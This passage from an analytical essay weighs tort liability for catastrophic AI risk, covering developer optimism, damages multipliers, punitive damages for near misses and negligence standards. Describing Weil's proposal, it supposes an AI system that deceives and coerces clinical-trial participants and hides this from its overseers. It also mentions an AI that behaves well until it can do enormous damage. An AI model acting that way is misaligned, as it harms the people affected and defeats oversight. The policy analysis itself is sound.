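The remaining argument for underestimation is indirect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, names overconfidence, availability bias and the winner's curse among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed startups. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the case for insurance, but the company did not fund the research.)

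Availability bias is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An industry that has never had a large accident has no vivid examples, so its members may underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. Overconfidence may matter most among founders, because people who doubt they will succeed are less likely to start a company.

The winner's curse comes from auctions. When bidders are unsure what something is worth, the one who overestimates its value the most tends to win, and so tends to overpay. In AI, the company that goes ahead first will tend to be the one with the lowest estimate of the risk. That company can underestimate the risk even if developers are right on average.

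A fully liable developer starts the project worth 20, which no precaution makes safer, only if it puts the risk below 2%. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of correctly putting the risk at 5%, a 10% chance of putting it at 1% and a 10% chance of putting it at 9%, so that the average estimate is correct. With one developer, there is a 10% chance that the project wrongly goes ahead. With ten developers judging independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%, and any that does believes the risk is 1%. Full liability doesn't prevent this, because the 2% threshold already assumes it.

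The effect is weaker if developers share evidence and therefore make the same mistakes, or if they learn from one another's restraint. A company that sees nine competitors turn down a profitable project has good reason to wonder whether they know something it doesn't. In a race, though, it may see their hesitation as a chance to get ahead.

Much of this argument depends on evidence from outside AI. The AI industry is young and has had no accident on the scale of the running example, but the claim that such conditions produce low estimates of risk comes from general theory and from studies of other people, such as the homeowners in the radon experiment. Unlike those homeowners, the leading AI companies employ many people to study the danger they are estimating. The winner's curse can arise without any psychological bias, as long as several developers make separate errors, so it is the part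 of the argument that applies most easily to AI.

### What laboratory heads and their staff say

Leaders of AI companies do not seem to think the danger is negligible. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of their estimates. Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the risk as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. These figures are at least as high as many outside estimates, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

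| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, quoted by Axios | AI goes "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Hubinger, quoted by Axios | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030, with mitigation | 12% |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
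| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date given | 5% (median) |

AI developers may issue public warnings for reasons other than concern about risk. Some readers took Hubinger's statement for fear marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to describe its risks, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. However, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone the warnings down, and warnings are more credible when investors dislike them.

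The sacrifices developers make for safety are better evidence of how they judge the risk than their statements are. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that OpenAI adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

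The same article, which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted their companies to stop training new ones. Multiple employees also thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This shows that some people in the companies recognize the danger, but not that the companies act on it. Executives make the decisions, so their estimate of the risk is the one that matters. Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

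Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), suggests how a developer can state a high estimate of the risk in public while working from a low one. Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risks depend on how people build and govern it and that the right choices can make them "very small." Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

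So someone who sees a 25% chance of disaster for the world can still give a much lower estimate for a careful company. In Franzoni's terms, the possible error is optimism about precautions. Suppose a developer puts the starting risk of a project at 25% and expects its precautions to remove 99% of it. With a harm of 1,000, the remaining expected harm is only 2.5, so a project worth 20 looks attractive even after sizable spending on safety. If the precautions instead remove 44% of the risk, the reduction that the Delphi experts expected for dangerous capabilities, the remaining expected harm is 140. The developer would have publicly stated a frightening risk and still gone ahead because it greatly underestimated the risk left after precautions.

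### Why a company might build anyway

A company may also go ahead without underestimating the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had previously worked at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," which low estimates of the risk would explain. Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the risks but were in a race because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

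Governments can reinforce the rivalry. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rules out a pause, arguing that China would not pause. The Delphi experts treated competition as a separate danger and gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and 7% with mitigation.

Underestimating risk and competing with rivals can lead companies to act the same way today, but the two problems call for different remedies. In the earlier example, a project is worth 20 and has an unavoidable expected harm of 50. A company that knows the true risk may still build if it expects to bear none of the harm, especially if a competitor would otherwise take the profit. Full liability would stop that company, because it would expect to pay 50 for its own system's harm whatever its competitors did. A company that puts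 the expected harm at 10 would still build under full liability, because it would expect to pay less than the project is worth. Liability therefore works better against a company that understands the risk and ignores it than against one that underestimates it, provided that the company can pay.

Differences in values are harder to correct. Amodei expects AI to cure major diseases and fears that authoritarian states will build it first if democratic countries stop. Someone who values the project at 60 instead of 20 will accept an expected harm of 50 even if they agree with outsiders about every probability, so showing them a more accurate risk estimate would not change their decision.

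An outside estimate could still matter if it measured how a company's presence changes the risk. Amodei argues that a careful company can make AI less dangerous overall than it would be if the company did not exist, though he admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. Suppose he thinks the world faces a 25% risk without Anthropic and 24% with it. An estimate that the total risk is 25% would give Anthropic no reason to stop, but an estimate that its presence raises the risk from 25% to 26% would. That difference is very hard to measure, so a company that strongly believes in its own good influence can easily be optimistic about it.

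### How secure is the premise?

The heads of leading laboratories do not think AI is safe. But it is plausible, and perhaps more likely than not, that they underestimate the risk that remains after their own precautions and act on those low estimates. The Hugging Face incident, the employees' complaints and the general evidence on optimism all support this, but none of them measures the size of the error. The fivefold gap in the running example could be much too large or much too small.

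The claim that developers underestimate risk is stronger for decisions about whether to go ahead with a project than for decisions about how much care to take. If typical developers estimate the risk correctly, most will take roughly the right amount of care. But a dangerous project can go ahead if just one capable developer has a low estimate of its risk. Several companies are competing, and experts' risk estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so it would be surprising if no developer had a low estimate.

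## Can larger damages close the gap?

On paper, larger damages can close the gap completely. A developer that sees only a fifth of the danger will still make the right decisions if it expects to pay five times the harm. Let θ (the Greek letter theta) stand for the developer's estimate as a fraction of the reference estimate, so that *q(x) = θp(x)*. With damages of *D*, the developer minimizes

*c(x) + θp(x)D*

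If the court sets *D = H/θ*, θ cancels and the developer minimizes *c(x) + p(x)H*, the true cost to everyone. The damages multiplier is the ratio of damages to harm, here 1/θ.

In the running example θ is one fifth, so damages rise from $1 trillion to $5 trillion. The developer still puts the starting risk at 1%, but it now expects to pay $50 billion instead of $10 billion if it takes no care. It therefore spends $3.91 billion on safety instead of $2.30 billion, and the total cost falls from $7.30 billion to the minimum of $4.91 billion. It also turns down the project worth $20 billion whose risk no precaution can reduce.

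Economists already recommend multiplying damages to address a different problem, injurers who escape liability. If only one victim in five sues, damages of five times the harm restore the right expected payment. AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* discusses a well-known version of this proposal by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who underestimates risk, but while a court can find out roughly how often victims sue, it has much more trouble finding out what a developer believed.

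For larger damages to cancel the error, the developer must also be wrong by the same factor at every level of care. The developer that overlooked four percentage points of irreducible risk, for example, was already spending the right amount on precautions, 2.30. Fivefold damages raise its spending to 3.91, which is too much, and it still expects a total cost of only 4.91. It therefore goes ahead with a project worth 20 whose true cost is now about 44. The court would have to multiply damages by about 18 million to make this developer drop the project.

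### Franzoni's argument for damages above harm

Franzoni proves that damages should exceed harm when the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does. The reason has nothing to do with correcting an error, since both beliefs are reasonable in the model. Let *v(x)* be the victim's estimate and *q(x)* the injurer's. The cost of accidents, with each side's share valued by its own beliefs, is

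*c(x) + v(x)H − [v(x) − q(x)]D*

The last term is the gain from disagreement. Suppose the developer promises victims an extra dollar if the harm occurs. A developer who puts the risk at 1% expects the promise to cost a cent, while victims who put it at 5% value it at five cents. Franzoni compares the promise to a lottery ticket that is worth more to its holder than to its issuer. But higher damages also lead the developer to spend more on care. Once damages exceed the harm, victims are better off if an accident happens, so extra care hurts them by making the payout less likely. The best level of damages balances this loss against the gain from disagreement.

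If the victims hold the reference estimate, the balance in the running example falls at exactly 5,000, the same as the multiplier that corrects the developer's error. The match is a coincidence of the example's curves. In Franzoni's model, damages rise above harm because the two sides disagree about how likely the harm is, whereas correcting the care decision depends on how much each side thinks precautions help. The developer that missed only the unpreventable risk would face higher damages under Franzoni's rule, although its care was already right.

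Franzoni also questions very large damages. Two litigants who both expect to win will prefer a trial to a settlement, but they can't both be right, so their agreement is a bet. Franzoni therefore applies a stricter test from the economist Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues. A change passes if both sides gain by their own beliefs and would also both gain under at least one belief they could share. Raising damages above the harm passes only if the extra spending on care is no more than *[1 − v(x)]H*.

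The running example passes easily, with extra spending of 1.61 against a limit of 999. But the shared belief that Franzoni uses to derive this limit is extreme, because both sides would have to think that harm was certain at the old level of care. If no precaution is available, larger damages are a pure bet unless they stop the project, since under any shared probability one side gains exactly what the other loses.

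Franzoni's result supports, in principle, damages greater than the harm caused, and Franzoni suggests them for new AI products that consumers reasonably distrust. But the model assumes that lawmakers can somehow find out what each side believes.

### One multiplier for several developers

The damages multiplier grows without limit as the developer's estimate of the risk approaches zero, and at zero no amount of damages is large enough. If the developer puts the risk at one in a million and the reference estimate is 5%, damages must be 50,000 times the harm, or $50 quadrillion for a $1 trillion harm.

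A single multiplier also can't suit developers with different estimates. Suppose three developers consider the project in the running example, which is worth 6, and the law sets damages at five times the harm. The reference estimate is still 5% before a developer takes any care.

| Developer's estimate before any care | Safety spending | Total cost the developer expects | Total cost by the reference estimate | Decision |
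|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.52 | 6.52 | 5.72 | Turns the project down |
| 1% | 3.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | Goes ahead, for a net gain of 1.09 |
| 0.1% | 1.61 | 2.61 | 11.61 | Goes ahead, for a net loss of 5.61 |

The multiplier makes the realistic developer drop a project it would have done well under ordinary damages. It is the right size for the second developer but too small for the third. With a multiplier of 50, the third would take exactly the right care, but the other two would not go ahead. A fourth developer, with an estimate of 0.01%, would still spend only 1.61.

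The problem is worse when no precaution is available. Projects should go ahead only if they are worth more than 50. With fivefold damages, the realist goes ahead only with projects worth more than 250, and so gives up every worthwhile one between 50 and 250. The second developer's threshold is 50, which is right. The least realistic developer goes ahead with any project worth more than 5, including every harmful one between 5 and 50.

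The winner's curse described earlier is a milder version of this effect under ordinary liability. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) consider the curse a strong reason to add rules that bind every company, whatever it thinks of the risk. A multiplier widens the difference between what realists and optimists expect to pay. For the project without precautions, the first and third developers' expected payments differ by 49 under ordinary damages and by 245 under fivefold damages.

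To give each developer its own multiplier, a court would have to reconstruct what the company believed about the risk when it made the decision. The company would have a strong incentive to record a high estimate and act on a lower one.

American law currently leans the other way. Courts award punitive damages, which are damages on top of compensation, mainly for malice or recklessness. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the usual standard as conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. A company that wrote down 5% and went ahead anyway is an obvious target. A company that sincerely believed 1% has a better defense, although it is the one whose conduct the multiplier is supposed to correct. (Franzoni suggests that, from the victims' point of view, an optimistic injurer may look reckless, so a court might sometimes punish it after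 all.)

### When the developer cannot pay

The running example has so far assumed that the developer has a trillion dollars to lose. Suppose instead that its assets are 500 (half a trillion dollars) and the harm is 1,000. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it is indifferent to the part of the damages it can't pay.

A judgment-proof developer with the correct estimate of 5% acts as if the harm were 500. It spends 3.22 on safety, and the total cost is 5.22, which is 0.31 above the minimum. Optimism alone raises the total cost 2.39 above the minimum. A developer that is both optimistic and judgment-proof spends 1.61, and the total cost is 11.61. That is 6.70 above the minimum, far more than the two separate losses combined. The asset ceiling halves the harm the developer counts, and optimism divides the result by five, so the developer counts only a tenth of the expected harm.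 The combined loss is so large because, as in the earlier calculations, the loss rises slowly for small errors and much faster for large ones.

Raising damages does not change the incentives of a developer with only 500 in assets, because it loses 500 whether it owes 1,000 or 5,000. A fivefold multiplier works in full only if the developer can pay five times the harm, so using a multiplier to correct for optimism makes the shortage of assets worse.

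The decision whether to go ahead also gets worse. A realistic developer with assets of 500 expects to lose 25 on the project that no precaution makes safer, so it still rejects the version worth 20. An optimistic developer with the same assets expects to lose 5, so it accepts that version.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion, but the release that risks the larger disaster is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

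Large damages can also encourage recklessness after the first accident. Ramakrishnan argues that if a company expects a pending lawsuit to ruin it, it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. It has less to lose from a second accident because it already expects to lose almost everything from the first. For an AI company in financial trouble, this might mean racing even faster.

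Insurance could increase how much a developer can pay in damages, and a legislature could require it. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told the AXRP podcast in 2024 that existing policies seemed to top out at around $10 billion, which is 1% of the harm in the running example.

Raising the ceiling on damages would not help with the worst outcomes, because nobody can sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe might still leave no working courts. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If so, ordinary damages cover only the smaller part of the expected harm, even for a developer who estimates risk perfectly.

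This was why Weil disagreed with Anthropic over a California AI bill in 2024. Anthropic asked lawmakers in a letter to rely on deterrence and hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil replied in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that the threat of a payment nobody could collect would not deter anyone.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting damages earlier. When an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

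Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

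The general rule, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the expected catastrophic harm among the people who can actually sue. With the letters simplified, one plaintiff's punitive damages are

*S = N × (C/T) × R*

Here *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages, *C* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *T* is the total compensable harm expected from the system. *R* measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, compared with the average for compensable injuries. The link is strong if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, but if they reduce that risk by only 10%, the link is weak and the award is smaller. Without *R*, a company could save money by preventing small accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe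 unchanged.

The word "expected" in the definition of *T* matters because a developer weighs an award by the chance of having to pay it. In the clinical trial, if the chance of a near miss was one in ten, a developer facing a $2 billion award expected to pay only $200 million. The award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. Weil's worked example leaves out this adjustment because it divides by the harm that actually occurred.

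The proposal eases the shortage of assets if near misses are common enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company could pay, but only up to ten times that sum with ten near misses.

It also helps when a developer underestimates the chance of a catastrophe but not the chance of a near miss. Weil defines *N* as the figure that a reasonable person would have reached with the information the developer had or should have had, not the developer's own figure. Suppose the project worth 20 that no precaution makes safer has a 5% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, after which nobody could collect anything, and a 50% chance of a near miss. The expected catastrophic harm is 50, so the award after a near miss should be 100, which a developer with assets of 500 can pay.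 A developer that agrees about the chance of a near miss and expects the court to award 100 expects to pay 50, so it drops the project even if it privately thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%.

But suppose the developer also underestimates near misses by a factor of five and puts their chance at 10%. It then expects to pay 10 and goes ahead, as it did under ordinary liability. Weil's scheme therefore works on developers that expect small failures but doubt that these could grow into large ones, and has much less effect on developers that think small failures are unlikely too.

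Weil accepts much of this. When asked on the AXRP podcast whether liability would influence people who don't believe in the danger, Weil named Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed existential risk. Weil agreed that liability alone would have little influence on such a company, and relied on compulsory insurance to bring in a more cautious decision-maker. Weil also concedes that the scheme fails if developers can be confident that near misses are unlikely. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce no near misses.

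The legal obstacles are considerable. The award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has read the Constitution as limiting that ratio. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness on their own, since they never followed Polinsky and Shavell's better-known advice either. A state legislature could drop it by statute, though the constitutional question might remain. Weil has kept to the proposal, and a notice from Harvard College (2026) for a February talk lists the same three parts: strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

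### Do early payments change beliefs?

A near miss is evidence of danger whether or not anyone has to pay damages for it. Suppose a developer considering a project worth 20 thinks there is a 20% chance that the project's risk is 5% and an 80% chance that it is 1%. Its estimate of the risk is then 1.8%, low enough to start the project. If near misses are five times as likely when the risk is 5%, a single one should raise the estimate to about 3.2%, and the developer should stop.

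Even a developer that dismisses the near miss as bad luck learns from the payment what courts charge for one. If juries consistently use figures near 5%, the developer has to plan for those figures in its next project, whether or not it agrees with them. A large award may also draw the attention of directors and investors who had left questions of risk to the engineers.

Such lessons may come too late. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between the filing of a lawsuit and the final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then. A settlement may not include any public finding about the risk. AI companies release new models every few months, so a company could build many generations before the first verdict. Weil answers that a statute could announce the rule in advance, so that companies would respond to expected awards before any court had made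 one. That would remove the delay, but companies would again be relying on their own forecasts of near misses.

Liability can also make developers' beliefs about risk less accurate. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the dangers of their systems, because a record of known risks helps plaintiffs and may expose the company to punitive damages. Larger damages strengthen this incentive. A company that avoids looking for evidence of danger will keep its low estimate for longer, so a high multiplier could preserve the error it is meant to offset.

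Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it loses a lawsuit and had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate the kind of risk involved. This would reward a developer for gathering evidence, whatever it found. But the extra damages are due only after an accident and a successful suit, so a developer that expects neither will discount them too. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before harm occurs.

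### The argument that disagreement favors liability

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that experts' disagreement about AI makes liability indispensable. Safety rules impose costs immediately, so lawmakers need broad agreement on the danger before they can justify strict ones. Approval systems need officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Under liability, people who disagree about the danger only have to agree that whoever causes harm should pay for it.

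Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, develop the argument in comments to a group advising California on AI policy. Liability, they write, leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know their systems best, and postpones key decisions until courts have more facts. It is also "proportional," because incentives adjust to the harm that occurs "or that AI companies expect to occur." (The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization where Weil is a fellow, published the comments as the authors' own views.)

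Liability keeps much of its appeal even when developers underestimate risk. A legislature can pass a liability law without settling whether the risk is 5% or 0.05%. The law costs companies little if the harm never happens, and it gives victims a claim if it does. Companies can also look for precautions that no official would have thought of.

The weak point in Weil and Arnold's argument is the claim that incentives are proportional to risk. A company pays for the harm that occurs, but it decides how to act based on the harm it expects. If its expectations are accurate, the two match on average and the claim holds. If it expects only a fifth of the harm it should, its incentive to prevent that harm is also a fifth of what it should be. A developer that thinks disaster is almost impossible has little reason to object to liability for one, which makes liability easy to agree on, but it also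 has little reason to change its behavior in response.

Weil could answer that the companies probably know better than anyone else. He comes close to saying this in the AXRP interview, where he remarks that Congress doesn't know better than the leading laboratories. If developers disagree with outsiders because they have private evidence that their systems are safe, liability lets them act on that evidence, while a rule based on outsiders' fears would ignore it. This is a strong argument about precautions, where developers' technical knowledge matters most. It is weaker for the decision whether to go ahead, because of the winner's curse: the developers who proceed tend to be those who have mistakenly underestimated the risk.

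The argument also doesn't carry over to punitive damages for near misses. Those awards depend on *N*, so someone has to estimate the catastrophic risk. Weil replies that every policy for reducing risk relies at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. Juries also don't have to be precise, since a company that gives an expected payment the same weight as a certain one will respond correctly as long as the juries' errors average out. But moving the estimate from legislatures to juries doesn't settle the disagreement about it. The experts who testify may differ as widely as the forecasters whose estimates of existential catastrophe ran from 0.12% to 20%. If juries tended to side with one camp, awards could be consistently wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

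Weil also told AXRP that if a developer releases a system that looked safe given everything anyone could have known, no policy short of a ban will prevent the resulting disaster. That is true when the reference estimate is itself too low. But in the running example, the available evidence already supports a risk estimate five times the developer's.

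## Does it help if courts set the standard of care?

Under negligence, a court decides which precautions a developer should have taken, and the developer decides only whether to comply. In the running example, a court that used the reference estimate would require $3.91 billion of safety spending. After a disaster, a developer would owe nothing if it had spent at least that much, and would owe for the whole harm if it had spent less.

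The developer that puts the starting risk at 1% can comply with the standard at a cost of 3.91. If it ignores the standard, its cheapest option is the same as under strict liability. It spends 2.30 and accepts an expected payment of 1, for a total of 3.30. This is less than the cost of complying, so it ignores the standard.

A less optimistic developer would comply if its risk estimate were above about 1.84%, which is 5% divided by *e*. At 2.5%, for instance, the developer expects to lose 4.22 by ignoring the standard, so it spends the full 3.91 to meet it. Under strict liability it would have spent 3.22. Mild optimism therefore doesn't reduce care under negligence, whereas every underestimate reduces it a little under strict liability. The difference arises because meeting the standard removes all liability at once, while under strict liability another dollar of care only makes a payment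 slightly less likely.

Raising damages also works better when courts set the standard than it does under strict liability. If damages are twice the harm, a developer that puts the risk at 1% expects to lose 4.00 by ignoring the standard and only 3.91 by meeting it, so it complies. Strict liability needs damages of five times the harm to produce the same care. The multiplier doesn't have to be exact, because a developer that complies pays no damages. With damages of 20 times the harm, developers that put the risk at 5%, 1% and 0.1% would all spend 3.91. A single multiplier can therefore work for developers with different risk estimates, which it can't under strict liability, at least as long as courts can reliably tell who complied. If they can't, careful developers will overspend for fear of a mistaken verdict.

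Doubling damages works equally well in the variant where each unit of spending removes only about 10% of the remaining risk. With ordinary damages, the optimistic developer spent nothing under strict liability, for a total cost of 50. With doubled damages, it spends 6.93 under strict liability, for a total cost of 31.93, and the required 16.09 under negligence, for the minimum total cost of 26.09.

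Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also gives better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer, because a careful company has some chance of owing nothing. In one of the article's examples, a company has $5 billion in assets and could do $200 billion of harm. Spending $10 million on safety cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and $200 million cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability the company spends $10 million, since it can lose only $5 billion. Under negligence it would spend $50 million if the court required that much. But it would ignore a requirement to spend $200 million, because spending $10 million and taking a 1% chance of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of only $60 million. As with optimism, negligence works when the shortage of assets is mild but not when it is severe.

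This analysis assumes that a developer that falls short of the standard of care pays for any disaster that follows. But as Ramakrishnan notes, the law also requires the victim to show that the lack of care caused the injury. Even a developer that spent 3.91 would leave a 0.1% chance of disaster, so some of a careless developer's disasters would have happened anyway. If courts could identify those perfectly, the developer would pay only for the rest, negligence would lose its advantage, and the multiplier needed in the example would go back to five. Courts can't be that precise about AI, but defendants will surely argue that the disaster would have happened even with proper care.

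### The decision to build

A compliant developer doesn't pay for the harm that its precautions fail to prevent, so it goes ahead too often whatever it believes about the risk. In the running example the mistake is small, because the remaining expected harm is 1 and the developer wrongly goes ahead only with projects worth between 3.91 and 4.91. When precautions are less effective, the range is 16.09 to 26.09.

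If no precaution can make a project safer, the court has none to require, so the developer owes nothing. Every project worth less than 50 then goes ahead, although none of them should. Strict liability would stop a realistic developer from starting any of these projects and the optimist from starting those worth less than 10.

A court could avoid this result by ruling that building the system was itself negligent. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil considers this impossible because negligence depends on whether the defendant should have added a precaution, and doesn't cover dangerous behavior that current science can't predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can and do condemn whole activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In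 *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passerby, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk.

The cricket club won that case, however, because the judges thought the risk was very small. Ramakrishnan also accepts that courts sometimes dismiss claims that an activity was negligent in itself, out of deference to social norms or to other branches of government. For example, no court will ask a jury whether a driver should have skipped the scenic route. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts will be as lenient with AI companies, and found no case in which one had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies say instead that they took reasonable precautions. The precedents show that a court may count not building as a required precaution,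 but they don't show that courts usually will.

Even if Ramakrishnan is right, the ruling would restrain realists more than optimists. The developer would have to pay for the harm, as under strict liability, so a realist would drop the project worth 20, but the optimist that puts the risk at 1% would still build. The optimist would stop only if it expected damages of more than twice the harm. That is possible, since Ramakrishnan thinks a company would invite punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then pleaded that it couldn't make the model safer.

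Some of the extra projects that negligence allows may be worthwhile. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because AI models bring large benefits to people who don't pay the developer, such as better defenses against cyberattacks, and strict liability doesn't reward the developer for those benefits. Suppose a project in the running example is worth 4 to the developer and another 2 to everyone else. Its total value of 6 exceeds its total cost with proper care, which is 4.91, so it should go ahead. A realistic developer would reject it under strict liability and accept it under negligence. But negligence lets the developer ignore the remaining harm whether or not the project helps anyone else, so it corrects for outside benefits only by chance.

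### Where the standard comes from

So far we have assumed that the court knows the reference estimate. In a technical field, real judges and juries rely on industry practice and expert witnesses for their estimate. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a departure from industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence.

If most of the industry puts the starting risk at 1%, its customary safety spending will be 2.30. A court that adopts this custom will require 2.30, leaving an expected harm of 5. The optimistic developer complies without changing anything. A realistic developer would have spent 3.91 under strict liability, but can now spend only 2.30 and owe nothing, so the rule lowers its level of care. Larger damages make no difference, because nobody is in breach.

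Expert witnesses may not correct the error. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent groups that test AI models, and that many of these people probably still own shares in the companies. The testers also depend on the companies for access. A victim may therefore struggle to find a qualified expert willing to testify that the whole industry is careless.

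Ramakrishnan suggests two changes that would reduce the industry's influence over the standard. Courts could let a jury infer negligence from a model's behavior alone when it malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a user's suicide or doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The victim would then not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. Legislatures could also impose extra damages, or make directors personally liable, when a developer causes a catastrophe that it might have avoided by taking a precaution that a comparable company already used. The standard would then follow the precautions of the most worried company instead of the typical one, but it would still be too low if every company underestimated the risk.

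### Does liability discourage developers from learning about risk?

A developer's risk estimate can change as it studies its systems, and the liability rule affects how much it wants to learn. Suppose nobody has studied the project in the running example, so a court would accept a risk estimate of 1% and require spending of 2.30, but a study would show that the risk is 5%. Under negligence, commissioning the study raises the developer's required spending to 3.91 without reducing its liability, because it would already have owed no damages after spending 2.30. Under strict liability, the same study lowers the developer's true expected cost from 7.30 to 4.91.

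Negligence law partly addresses the underestimation of risk, because courts can hold a developer to what it should have known. A developer that never studied a risk may be in breach for that failure. But the court then has to work out what a study would have found.

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to research the risk, but the same low estimate that makes the developer careless also makes it undervalue that research. If its 1% estimate already allows for a one-in-twenty chance that the true risk is 5%, it would value a study that settles the question at only about 0.14. Because the true risk is 5%, the study is actually worth 2.39.

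Legal exposure can turn a weak incentive to investigate risks into a reason not to, because, as Ramakrishnan warns, a record of known risks helps plaintiffs. Makers of other hazardous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test and report. AI developers have faced little such regulation, and they employ so many of the world's AI experts that society depends on them to find the dangers.

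In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues proposed that legislatures require companies to investigate and document risks, declare that doing so counts as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks. By 2026, Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors, had become more doubtful about strict liability, because juries would still award more against a company that knew about the danger, and because strict liability gives companies more reason to hide what caused a harm. A company that publishes a model for download, instead of running it on its own servers, gives up the ability to log how people use it, so the victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, choosing the riskier release for no good reason at least makes a court more likely to find the company careless.

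Ramakrishnan also proposes extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose a harmful incident, and personal liability for directors if their company causes a catastrophe and had not hired independent investigators. The people who make the decisions would then be liable even if the company is bankrupt.

The best reply to Ramakrishnan's worry is that lawsuits also reveal information. To prove negligence, victims have to find out what the company did. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week before releasing the chatbot he used. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan cites research in which private lawyers' investigations helped start car recalls. But this kind of learning begins only after someone has been hurt, and a settlement can end it early.

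It is also unclear how much liability now discourages AI companies from studying risks. Ramakrishnan's evidence comes mostly from toxic substances and other dangerous products. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, a finding that a company afraid of lawsuits might have avoided making. Liability may be more likely to discourage studies that outsiders would not notice were missing.

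### American law in late 2026

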